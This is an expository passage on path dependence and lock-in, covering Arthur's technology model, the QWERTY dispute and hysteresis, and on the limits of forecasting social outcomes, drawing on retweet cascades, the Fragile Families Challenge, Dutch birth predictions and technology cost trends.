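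Positive feedback is not sufficient for equilibrium dependence either. Page describes an urn in which drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time, but brown balls multiply so much faster than maroon ones that brown takes over every time. Positive feedback is also not necessary, because events can favour one another in pairs. If red draws add maroon balls and maroon draws add red ones, while green and brown do the same for each other, each colour reduces its own chances on the next draw, but the long-run split between the two pairs can take any value.

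Researchers who have data but don't know the rule governing the system need a statistical test for history dependence. In *A Formulation of Path Dependence with an Empirical Example*, Jackson and Kollman derive a condition from the share of last period's value that carries over into this one. If the share always stays below 1, current conditions determine where the system ends up. For the sequence of past events to affect the final outcome in common models, the share has to change over time and reach 1 at some point. If 90 per cent of a shock carries over each year, half a per cent of it remains after fifty years. If 99 per cent carries over, 61 per cent remains, and if all of it does, the shock is permanent. With only fifty years of data, a researcher would struggle to distinguish a 99 per cent carry-over from a full one, although the shock eventually fades in the first case and never does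 in the second.

### Two competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur showed how permanent effects could arise among buyers who all choose sensibly. In the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), a working paper that preceded his much-cited 1989 article, two new technologies, A and B, replace an outdated one. People choose one after another, in random order, and each keeps the technology they choose. Half of them, called R-agents, naturally prefer A, and the other half, called S-agents, naturally prefer B.

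Each technology improves as more people adopt it. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of adopters so far, the payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R-agent | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-agent | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

An S-agent gives up B once A's lead makes up for the natural preference, that is, when

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

R-agents give up A under the corresponding condition. Suppose, for example, that everyone's natural preference is worth 21 points and each earlier adopter of an option adds 2 points to it. When A leads by 10 adopters, its advantage from adoption is 20 points and S-agents still choose B. When it leads by 11, the advantage is 22 points, and from then on everyone chooses A.

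Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. The first technology to lead by 11 gains every later adopter. Reaching that lead takes 121 adopters on average. When the two technologies are level, each has an even chance of getting there first, but a lead of 5 raises the leader's chance to 73 per cent and a lead of 9 to 91 per cent.

With constant payoffs ($r = s = 0$), each type always chooses its favourite, and the market shares approach 50 per cent each. If adoption makes a technology less attractive, for instance because hydroelectric companies use up the best dam sites, the lead cannot grow beyond a fixed limit, so the shares again even out. In both cases a forecaster can predict the final shares without knowing the order in which adopters arrive. With positive feedback, the forecaster can predict only that one technology will win and how likely each is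 to do so.

The winner need not be the better option. Suppose A is worth 10 points plus 1 for each earlier adopter, B is worth 8 points plus 2 for each, and everyone has the same tastes. The first person chooses A, so the next person finds A worth 11 and B still worth 8. That person and everyone after them also choose A, because it is the better option at the time. After 100 adopters, A is worth 110 points, but B would have been worth 208 if they had all chosen it.

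Positive feedback does not always end in a monopoly. If improvements run out, each type of adopter may return to the technology it naturally prefers, and the technologies can share the market. Arthur gives the example of two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, which coexisted into the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of cotton.

It is hard to tell from the historical record whether a real market was open in this way, and Arthur and Page disagree about the case of cars. Arthur suggests that steam engines might have been better than petrol engines if engineers had developed them as much, and that petrol gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily superior. Page thinks petrol would have won almost every time if history could be rerun. He compares it with electric cars, which sold better at first, and points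 out that drivers could carry petrol in a can and that most Americans lived in the countryside. Both accounts include positive feedback, but they differ on whether petrol's feedback was strong enough for it to win from almost any starting point.

### What makes an outcome hard to leave

Lock-in means that a history-dependent outcome has become very costly to leave. In the toy market, the subsidy needed to leave it grows with every sale. A subsidy of 2 points for buyers of B is enough to bring S-agents back when A leads by 11, but 180 points are needed when A leads by 100. Arthur concludes that governments should act early if they have a clear favourite. He also warns that subsidies for a technology that has fallen behind are hard to get right, because a small one has no effect and a large one may drive out the leader.

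People can be stuck even when all of them would benefit from moving. Let $g$ be each person's gain from the better alternative, $c$ the cost of switching, and $n$ the additional loss from being the only one to switch, such as having nobody to exchange files with. A person will switch alone only if $g > c + n$, but everyone would gain from switching together if $g > c$. A worse option therefore persists, to everyone's disadvantage, when

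$$c < g < c + n.$$

If the gain from switching is smaller than the switching cost $c$, staying put is sensible, even though a newcomer with no old habits might choose differently. If the gain is larger than $c + n$, where $n$ is the loss from isolation, people will switch on their own. For example, if $c = 4$ and $n = 8$, everyone stays stuck when the gain is 10, but people switch when it is 13.

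The loss from switching alone disappears if everyone switches at once, so an authority that can coordinate people can sometimes end a lock-in that no individual could. In September 1967, for example, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right.

Page points out that shared benefits alone do not cause lock-in. In one of his examples, five people can each buy either or both of two typewriters, and each sale of a model makes that model more useful to everyone else. If they are happy to own both, everyone ends up with both, whichever sold first. History matters when each sale of one model makes the other less worth having, because people want only one typewriter, learn only one layout or have limited money and space. A forecaster looking for lock-in should therefore check whether choosing one option excludes the others, as well as whether popularity attracts more users.

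### Hysteresis

An effect can persist after its cause has gone, which is known as hysteresis. For example, the rise of the American dollar in the first half of the 1980s lowered the dollar value of goods sold on world markets, and many American factories closed. When the dollar fell again, some of them could have covered their running costs, but reopening was too expensive.

Suppose a factory makes a part that sells for 100 German marks. At average exchange rates this was about $55 in 1980, $34 in 1985 and $56 in 1987. Running the factory costs $45 per part, and reopening it after a closure adds another $15 per part, spread over future output. The factory operates in 1980 and closes by 1985. In 1987 the price is back to its old level, but reopening would require a price of at least $60, so the factory stays closed. If it had stayed open through 1985, it would be earning $11 per part in 1987.

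Between $45 and $60, an open factory stays open and a closed one stays closed, so the exchange rate alone doesn't determine output. This is another example of multiple stable states, here without any role for chance. A what-if analysis of American output at the 1980 exchange rate would be wrong for 1987 unless it also specified which factories were still open.

The effects of a policy can also outlast the policy, for better or worse. In Arthur's market, if a subsidy takes B past the critical lead, buyers will keep choosing B even if the subsidy ends the next day.

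### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known case of history dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. San Miguel and colleagues used it as an example of path-dependent dynamics when they set out FuturICT's scientific challenges, but economists disagree about what it illustrates.

In David's account, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard around 1870 to stop the machine's typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, from jamming. The gunmaker Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and designs without this problem were already appearing. The ten letters in the middle row of one rival, the "Ideal" keyboard, could spell over 70 per cent of English words. But touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, was taught on Remingtons, and by the mid-1890s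 the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David attributes this to three features of the system:

- A typewriter was worth more if there were typists who knew its layout, and a layout was worth more to typists if offices had machines to match.
- Each additional user therefore made QWERTY cheaper for the others.
- Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, so the machines adapted to the people.

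Paul David concludes that the typewriter industry settled too early on the wrong system, QWERTY. His main evidence is the performance of typists using the layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. They held most typing speed records, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the record of early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. The Navy study was weak because its two groups of typists were not comparable and it measured their progress differently. It used the Dvorak group's speeds on the first and last days of training but averaged the QWERTY group's speeds over the first four and last four days, which understates any improvement.

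A better-controlled test by Earle Strong for the US government's General Services Administration had the opposite result, according to the encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout*. Typists needed about 100 hours of retraining to type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. Strong then gave them further training alongside equally able typists who practised on QWERTY, and found no advantage for Dvorak. This is good evidence against retraining experienced typists, but weaker evidence about beginners, who have no habits to unlearn. Time magazine reported that teachers at a University of Chicago school claimed children learned twice as fast on Dvorak, but this claim did not come from a controlled trial.

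The Navy's figure is also a problem for David's argument, because the larger Dvorak's advantage was, the harder it is to explain why employers didn't adopt it. If retraining had paid for itself in ten days, an employer with its own machines could have switched without waiting for anyone else. David replies that firms had little reason to pay for a skill that typists could take to another job. But the employer would have recovered its costs quickly, and few other offices would have had Dvorak machines.

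Further evidence concerns how QWERTY came about. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, started from the fact that typebars mainly jammed when two neighbouring ones moved in quick succession. Using the mechanism of an 1896 Remington, he counted how often neighbouring letters come together in Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*:

| Layout | Neighbouring pairs in the novel | One pair every |
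| --- | --- | --- |
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

Kay infers that Sholes deliberately put letters side by side if they rarely occur together in English, and that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit, not by accident. Two years earlier, Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, had presented similar experiments as strong evidence that QWERTY was path-dependent. The two readings are compatible because the layout was an excellent solution to a problem that later typewriters did not have, and it remained in use on them. Arthur had described this as the most common kind of lock-in, in which people adopt a technology for good reasons and conditions then change.

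The dispute combines the claim that QWERTY is inferior with the claim that another layout could have won. Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about inferiority, at least in the comparison with Dvorak, and that would be enough for a government deciding whether to pay for new keyboards. But it would not have helped a forecaster in 1880, because if several layouts were about equally good, quality could not have shown which would become the standard. In the experiments on crowds, too, the less appealing option was most likely to win when the two were closely matched.

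Whether another layout could have won is uncertain. Remington's early lead, the timing of touch typing and Kay's counts all suggest that QWERTY had better odds than its rivals by the late 1880s, but nobody can rerun the decade to test this. Experiments provide only indirect evidence. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) quotes a laboratory study of sixty contests between platforms in which the participants never got stuck on the inferior one, even when it had a substantial head start. The result is a reason not to assume that early leaders always win, though people in a laboratory do not have years of typing habits to give up.

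### Memory that comes from a missing variable

A system can appear to depend on its past simply because the forecaster has not measured enough of its present. In epidemic A, the milder of the two with the same early curve, 10 per cent of the population is infectious at two points, once while infections are rising and once while they are falling. An official who sees only today's figure cannot tell whether infections will rise or fall tomorrow. An official who also had yesterday's figure could tell, so the epidemic appears to depend on its past.

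The model has no history dependence. On the way up, about 77 per cent of people are still susceptible and infections grow by about 11 per cent a day. On the way down, only about 30 per cent are susceptible and infections shrink by about 8 per cent a day. If blood tests show the official how many people are susceptible, yesterday's infection figure doesn't improve the forecast.

The same applies to the other examples. The past exchange rate matters to someone forecasting American output only if they don't know which factories are open. In Arthur's market, A's current lead contains everything relevant about earlier sales, so *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as the state of the system. Someone who can count the balls in Pólya's urn doesn't need a record of the draws. In principle, the present state can always replace the history, because, as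 Page notes, one can define the state to include the entire history. But that only relabels the history, and the idea is useful when a few quantities that someone could measure today can replace a long record.

Data may not even reveal whether the past had any effect. Suppose someone picks a coin at random from a batch in which every bias between 0 and 100 per cent is equally common, then tosses it repeatedly. The chance of three heads followed by a tail is 1 in 20, the same as for three reds and a white from the urn, and the probabilities match for every other sequence too. Yet the tosses do not influence one another, and the coin's bias fixes the long-run share of heads before the first toss. An observer who sees eight heads in ten tosses should forecast a long-run share of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.12, the same forecast as for the urn.

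The difference appears when someone intervenes. Adding eight white balls to the urn at the start lowers the expected final share of red from 50 to 10 per cent, but recording eight false tails doesn't change the coin's chance of landing heads. A company deciding whether to pay for early customers has to tell these cases apart, since early sales may have caused later ones or may only have revealed a good product.

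Repeated runs can also distinguish the two. The same coin gives about the same share of heads in each run, while urns that start with the same contents end up with very different contents. The parallel music markets provided this kind of evidence, but historians of the typewriter can't get it because they have only one run to study.

This narrows the third premise of the argument against long-term forecasts, that the same rules can lead to different outcomes. If the past seems to matter only because part of the present is unmeasured, the problem belongs under the second premise, and better data could remove it. The third premise then covers only systems that amplify chance events that have not yet happened. For example, we know the urn's starting contents but still cannot predict its final share.

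Arthur would go further and treat even chance as missing information. He defines small events as those too detailed for the observer's model to include, such as a dog running into the road on an island where drivers have not yet settled on which side to use. He assumes that an observer with infinitely detailed knowledge could foresee the result. On that view the second and third premises differ only in degree. The difference still matters to forecasters, because they can hope to count susceptible people or open factories, but nobody will ever have a complete list of small events.

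The premise also stops applying once a system is clearly heading for one of its end states, as the messaging apps were by week 4. A forecaster in 1880 could not have reliably predicted the standard keyboard of 1950, but by 1900 someone who knew how many typists had learned QWERTY could have made a very good guess, even without knowing about Sholes or his typebars.

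## How much of the outcome can be predicted

The urn and typewriter examples show why some uncertainty remains after any amount of research, but not how much remains in real systems. Researchers measure this with the predictability ceiling, the best accuracy any forecast could reach with a given kind of information. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) explains why the ceiling is useful to forecasters. If current forecasts fall far short of it, better methods are worth developing. If they are already close to it, better methods will hardly help, even if the forecasts are poor.

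### Skill and luck

A simple formula for the ceiling comes from Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. They divide the causes of success, such as a film's audience, into skill and luck. Skill covers every stable attribute that bears on success, including quality, appeal and how well something suits its moment. Luck is the randomness that remains. If $S$ is success and $Q$ is skill, the share of the variance in success that is left once skill is fixed is

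$$F = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid Q)]}{\mathrm{Var}(S)} = 1 - R^2.$$

$R^2$ is a common score for forecasts, equal to 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always predicting the average. The $R^2$ in the formula is the best achievable score, because the imagined forecaster knows $Q$ exactly and knows how it affects success.

Suppose half the videos on a website are good and average 120 shares, while the other half average 80. Luck spreads the results around these averages with a standard deviation of 40. The variance from luck is $40^2 = 1600$, and the difference between good and bad videos adds $20^2 = 400$. So $F$ is 1600/2000, or 0.8, and nobody can score above 0.2. Guessing 100 shares for every video gives a typical error of about 45, and knowing exactly which videos are good only reduces it to 40.

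As the example suggests, $R^2$ makes forecasts look a little better than they are. An $R^2$ of 0.5 means that the typical error is 29 per cent smaller than it would be from always predicting the average, and halving the error requires an $R^2$ of 0.75.

Forecasters also make errors because their data are incomplete or their models are wrong. In a list of failed predictions, these errors look the same as bad luck, but more effort can reduce only the errors. Martin and colleagues wanted to know how much of the failure in a real case came from each.

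### Predicting retweets

The study used Twitter, now called X, because it offered far more data than most social systems. When a user posts a link, followers can repost it to their own followers, forming a chain called a cascade. The researchers collected 852 million tweets containing links from February 2015 and predicted the size of each cascade using only information available when the tweet was posted. They fitted their models to the first three weeks of data and tested them on the last.

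| Information available to the model | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- |
| The link's content and its past success | Below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | About 0.2 |
| The same, plus how often people had retweeted the user before | 0.42 |
| The best result, on tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

The best model explained less than half the variance, and the user's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the information together. Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the rest was luck, though they acknowledged that better data or models might appear. This pattern is weak evidence by itself, because the variance explained also stops rising when every available variable measures much the same thing and nobody has recorded the one that matters.

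One study simulated a network of 7 million users in which every factor affecting a post's spread, other than chance, was known. Posts spread like epidemics in the SIR model, and a post's reproduction number represented its quality. The study ran 1,000 cascades for each combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 reproduction numbers. Runs with the same starting user and reproduction number began identically, so any difference in size between them was due to chance.

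When every post had the same quality and reproduction numbers resembled Twitter's, the ceiling on predictive accuracy was 0.93. When quality averaged 0.2 and varied by 15 per cent, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew each post's quality exactly. The researchers think this is probably because a more varied set includes some highly infectious posts, whose cascades are larger and more erratic.

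Martin and colleagues then gave the forecaster only an estimate of each post's reproduction number, which was 0.3 for all posts. The best score was 0.8 when the estimate's typical error was 20 per cent, and below 0.6 when it was 30 per cent. Few people could judge the appeal of an unpublished song or product that precisely, so they concluded that the realistic limit is not far from the 0.48 they achieved.

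The exact figures depend on a simplified model of sharing, and $R^2$ is sensitive to a few huge cascades. Still, the drop from 0.93 to 0.60 happened with perfect information, so more data about the posts could not have prevented it.

### Before the start or after it

All these forecasts used only what was known before the process began. Many studies that claim to predict viral posts instead wait until a post has started to spread and then predict how far it will go, which Martin and colleagues call "peeking". Film studios do the same when they estimate total ticket sales from the opening weekend.

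Forecasts that use early results are much more accurate than those made beforehand, because early success makes later success more likely. In Pólya's urn, the best possible $R^2$ for the final share is $n/(n+2)$ after $n$ draws, which is 0 before the first draw, 0.83 after ten and 0.98 after a hundred.

A distributor can use a film's opening-weekend results to decide how many cinemas should keep showing it. But those results don't help someone decide which film to make, and Martin and colleagues think people who ask for predictions usually want that kind of help. A claim that hits are predictable means little unless we know when the forecast was made.

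### The Fragile Families Challenge

The sociologist Matthew Salganik, who had run the parallel music markets, later helped to organise a test of how well anyone could predict what would happen to particular children and their families. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

The Fragile Families Challenge used data from an American study of thousands of children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children themselves, at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. The organisers gave participants 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years up to age 9, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. Participants could use any method to predict these outcomes for the other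 half. Because 160 teams tried and the organisers withheld the answers until the end, one researcher's choices could not explain a poor result.

The best $R^2$ was 0.23 for material hardship (such as being unable to pay bills), 0.19 for school grades, and about 0.05 for the child's perseverance, eviction, a parent's job loss and a parent's job training. The winning forecast of grades had a typical error only 10 per cent smaller than the error from predicting the average for everyone. A model with four variables did nearly as well as the winners. Three of the variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9.

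The size of the error also depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method a team used. The hardest cases to predict were children with unusually high or low grades and families that had an eviction or a job loss. A true forecast would have been harder still, because teams would have had no outcomes from age 15 to learn from.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that the scores for yes-or-no outcomes are difficult to compare, because 21 per cent of the families had a layoff but only 6 per cent an eviction. Suppose one family in ten had a 24 per cent risk of eviction and the others had a 4 per cent risk. A forecaster who knew every family's exact risk would have an $R^2$ of only 0.064, yet a charity could use that knowledge to find the families six times as likely as the others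 to be evicted. A low $R^2$ for a rare event means that nobody can say which families it will strike, but the forecasts may still separate high risks from low ones.

Sara McLanahan, who led the underlying study, saw two possible conclusions (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Either luck matters a great deal in people's lives, or social scientists' theories leave out important variables. She thought it was too early to tell which.

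### Where the errors came from

Some of the same researchers went back to the families to find out. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the average squared error into two parts. Let $X$ be everything recorded about a child, $Y$ the child's grades and $\hat f(X)$ the prediction. Then

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat f(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2\big].$$

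The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which exists because children with identical records get different grades. Dividing it by the variance of $Y$ gives Martin and colleagues' $F$ for the information in $X$. The second term is the learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average grade for children with the same record.

The team conducted 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They deliberately included many children whose grades, on a scale from 1.00 to 4.00, were far above or below what the Challenge's best algorithm had predicted. The main interviewer in each case did not know the grades.

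| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the family described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took online classes in the basement that term and played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents gave her a home |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Fights with her mother, far worse than the survey's lowest category suggested |

Charles moved to the basement after the last survey that the teams could use. A girl named Bella had a stable childhood until her father died and her mother became depressed, also after that survey. The surveys had no question about Lola's neighbour. Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother and chose "not very close", the lowest option.

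These stories came from interviews held years later, when families already knew how things had turned out, so they may have picked out causes that fitted the outcome. But the interviewers also looked for a few extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, and found none. Each important missing fact seemed to matter for only a few children.

Collecting more data is therefore not a simple remedy. Data on more families would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error, while measuring more variables would reduce the irreducible error but make learning harder. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only effects of single variables and pairs, an algorithm would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from about 2,000 families.

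### More outcomes, more people and newer methods

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tests 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

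A few outcomes were much easier to predict. Whether the child's main carer was married to the other parent scored 0.63, the child's height 0.62 and household income 0.53. Most of these change slowly or follow a regular course, so data from the child's early years help a lot in predicting them. The complicated models had a median gain of only 0.01 over a regression on a single variable. The gain for height was 0.29, but there the single variable was the child's sex, and adding the child's height ranking at age 9 to the regression was enough to match the best model.

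Cantrell and colleagues applied established methods to data on about 2,100 families. A Dutch competition tested whether data on far more people and newer techniques would improve predictions. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a detailed survey. A smaller group also had official records on the whole population, including incomes, jobs, homes and relatives.

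The organisers scored the entries with a measure called F1 (which has nothing to do with Martin and colleagues' $F$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Here $P$ is the precision, the share of people predicted to have a child who did, and $R$ is the recall, the share of actual parents whom the model identified.

| | Survey | Population records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with known outcomes | 1,382 | About 6 million |
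| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| Best F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

The two F1 scores are not strictly comparable, because a larger share of the survey group had children. But when the organisers tested both winning models on the same people, the one based on population records still did no better. That model's accuracy barely improved with training data on more than about 100,000 people. A fine-tuned large language model and a transformer trained on people's life histories each scored 0.57, slightly below the older tree-based method that won. The survey's main advantage was a question about whether people intended to have a child. A model that used only this question scored 0.64.

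In this study, Sivak and colleagues also estimated the ceiling without relying on the forecasters' failures, which the Challenge did not do. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership and intentions affected whether people tried for a child, and the forecaster knew all three. Chance determined how soon a couple conceived and whether the pregnancy lasted, at rates taken from medical research. It also produced some unplanned births. The ceiling is 0.94 for the survey if failed contraception accounts for 1 per cent of births, and 0.86 if it accounts for 17 per cent, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned.

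Biology alone does not explain why the best forecasts were not more accurate. The rest of the gap could reflect missing information, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance. The simulated couples never separated, changed their minds or postponed trying, so the true limit on accuracy is probably lower than the simulated one. But better medical data might explain some of what the simulation treats as luck, such as how easily a particular person conceives.

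Newer methods may do better with different information. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) reports success in predicting cognition and education from essays that British children born in 1958 wrote at school. An essay is a sample of the abilities that a cognitive test measures, so part of this result is measurement rather than forecasting. Predicting education is closer to the Challenge's task, and that result is a good reason not to treat an $R^2$ of 0.19 for grades as final. It is unknown whether the result would hold for children today, as the paper notes.

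### Whether anyone can know the ceiling

Some researchers object to treating any of these numbers as a fixed limit on how predictable lives are. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that "irreducible" error is irreducible only relative to the information available. Researchers have recently begun to use genetic and epigenetic data that earlier forecasters could not have collected, and nobody knows what will become measurable next. On this view, nobody can tell whether all the avoidable error has been removed, so claims about predictability should be limited to current data and technology.

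The best score in the Fragile Families Challenge shows only that life outcomes can be predicted at least that well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly concludes that the Challenge does not show life outcomes to be inherently unpredictable. The Challenge does support the narrower claim that predictions from the data usually available will be poor.

The objection is weaker where researchers can estimate luck directly. In the simulated Twitter network and the music markets, they could start from the same conditions many times and see how much the outcomes differed. In the Dutch study, they knew a good deal about the process that produced the chance events. Neither approach is possible for events such as the fall of a government, and there Yan and Rahal's caution is right.

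### What forecasters have predicted well

The low scores are for predictions about particular people and posts. Some long-range forecasts of totals and trends have done much better, and the best-documented are forecasts of technology costs. *How predictable is technological progress?*, a 2016 study by J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, systematically tested such forecasts for 53 technologies.

They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it moves by a constant amount $\mu$, negative if the cost is falling, plus a random shock with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a forecaster estimates the trend from $m$ years of data and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the variance of the error in the simplest version is

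$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from errors in estimating the trend. The second grows with the square of the forecast horizon, so it becomes the larger term once the horizon is longer than the historical record.

Suppose a technology's cost falls by about 10 per cent a year, with yearly shocks of about 15 per cent, and 30 years of data are available. The central forecast for its cost in ten years is 37 per cent of today's, with about a two-in-three chance that the actual cost will be between 21 and 64 per cent of today's. That range is too wide for a point forecast to be much use, but there is about a 97 per cent chance that the technology will be cheaper than it is today.

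Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting from many past dates, using only the data available at each date. After they allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the errors were about as large as their theory predicted. The method therefore estimated the uncertainty of its forecasts fairly accurately, as a probabilistic method should.

Rupert Way and colleagues applied similar methods to energy in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, published in 2022. They compared the actual fall in the cost of solar power between 2010 and 2020 with 2,905 projections from large energy and climate models. The projected falls averaged 2.6 per cent a year and none reached 6 per cent, but the cost fell by about 15 per cent a year. A detailed model can therefore do much worse than a trend line if its builders put cautious assumptions into it. However,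 long cost records exist mainly for technologies that survived, so these results are weaker evidence of how well a trend line would predict the cost of a new invention.

Population forecasts have also succeeded. In 1958 the United Nations projected that the world would have about 6.3 billion people in 2000, and the actual number was about 6.1 billion. Populations change slowly, and most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born.

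This is compatible with the failure to predict which Dutch people would have children, because individual luck largely cancels out in a total. If a million people each independently have a 15 per cent chance of having a child, the expected number of parents is 150,000, with a standard deviation of only about 360. Cantrell and colleagues found a milder version of this effect, with a median $R^2$ of 0.06 for measures that combined several survey questions and 0.02 for the others.

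But luck cancels out in a total only if people's choices are independent. A recession or a new policy can shift millions of decisions in the same direction, and the resulting forecast error does not shrink as the population grows. When people copy one another, as in the music markets, a total can be as unpredictable as a single choice.

Outcomes are also easier to predict over short horizons. Daily weather forecasts are useful for up to about two weeks. *As good as it gets?* (2024) notes that chaos makes them practically impossible beyond that. Yan and Rahal point out that a person's vote is easier to predict for the next election than for the one three elections from now. Short-range forecasts often succeed because little changes in between, so meteorologists compare theirs with the rule that tomorrow will be like today. They call the improvement over such a simple rule "skill", a word Martin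 and colleagues use differently.

### Experts looking decades ahead

Many decisions depend on rare political events, which have no cost curve to extrapolate. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has scored expert predictions for decades, and his colleagues, examined forecasts of such events made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists and generalists had estimated the chance that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

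Specialists made more accurate forecasts than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the topics where expertise had given no advantage in the short run. Specialists may have done better on nuclear weapons because a nuclear programme takes years and leaves traces they can recognise, whereas a border may depend on a sudden political collapse like those of 1989.

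The researchers chose these topics to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Borders and nuclear arsenals rarely change, so someone who always predicts no change will usually be right. That makes the specialists' success on nuclear weapons more impressive, but it is not evidence that they could foresee a financial crisis 25 years ahead.

### Unpredictable in principle or only in practice

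Philosophers disagree about whether a better-informed forecaster could always have done better. *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (Lohse, 2025) distinguishes two positions. If social phenomena are weakly emergent, they are hard to predict from facts about individuals only because people know too little or lack the right methods. If they are strongly emergent, no amount of knowledge about individuals would be enough to predict them, because of how the world is organised.

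An intermediate case is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of people live on a grid, and each moves only if the share of neighbours of the other kind exceeds a threshold, such as 70 per cent. Separate neighbourhoods still form. Nobody can deduce the pattern directly from the rules without running the model step by step, and the philosopher Mark Bedau doubts that this counts as prediction. Lohse replies that a computer can run the steps faster than real people move house, so the result is available before the event. He adds that refusing to call it a prediction would exclude much of what scientists ordinarily call prediction.

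Lohse then considers three arguments that social phenomena are unpredictable in principle: social systems are too opaque, they are chaotic, or the laws that connect individuals to social outcomes cannot be derived from facts about individuals. He rejects all three because they do not fit what social scientists actually do. His standard for prediction is only a rough forecast of how a system will develop, with some probability attached. He notes that no philosopher of social science expects a detailed account of what a group will do on a given day.

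By that standard his conclusion is reasonable. Rough forecasts are still possible in chaotic systems, for instance, as Sornette argued. But exact outcomes are harder to predict. In the music markets, the retweets and the births, part of the outcome remains unpredictable even with all the available information.

None of these studies can show whether that remainder is truly random or, as Arthur assumed, due to missing information. The Twitter simulation used a random number generator to decide who shared a post, so chance was built in. In real life the same decision has causes, such as whether someone looked at their phone before the post scrolled away. Sivak and colleagues similarly note that some of what they count as chance in conception may have causes in the body, but that predicting it would require data on individual cells that nobody is likely to have.

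A forecaster doesn't need to know whether an outcome depends on pure chance or on causes that nobody can observe in time, because both have the same effect on a forecast. The difference matters more to someone planning research, since a limit on prediction that comes from unobserved causes can rise or fall. Helbing and Balietti point out that the rules of a society change, unlike the laws of physics as far as anyone knows. A limit measured on Twitter in 2015 therefore need not apply now that the platform has changed how it chooses which posts users see.

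## What-if analysis with ranges of outcomes

Analysts use what-if analysis to find options that give acceptable results under every set of assumptions the evidence allows. For example, a 70 per cent cut in transmission gives acceptable results in both epidemics A and B.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. State the decision: who is choosing, what they could do, and which outcomes they care about.
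2. List what nobody knows, including uncertain parameters, unmeasured starting conditions and rival models of how the system works.
3. Compare each combination of these with the data, and keep every one that fits.
4. Run each option in all the surviving models, many times over, with different chance events.
5. Report the range of outcomes for each option and the conditions that produce its bad end.
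6. Choose an option that does acceptably throughout the range, or as much of it as possible.
7. Watch what happens, discard the models that new data contradict, and revise the choice.

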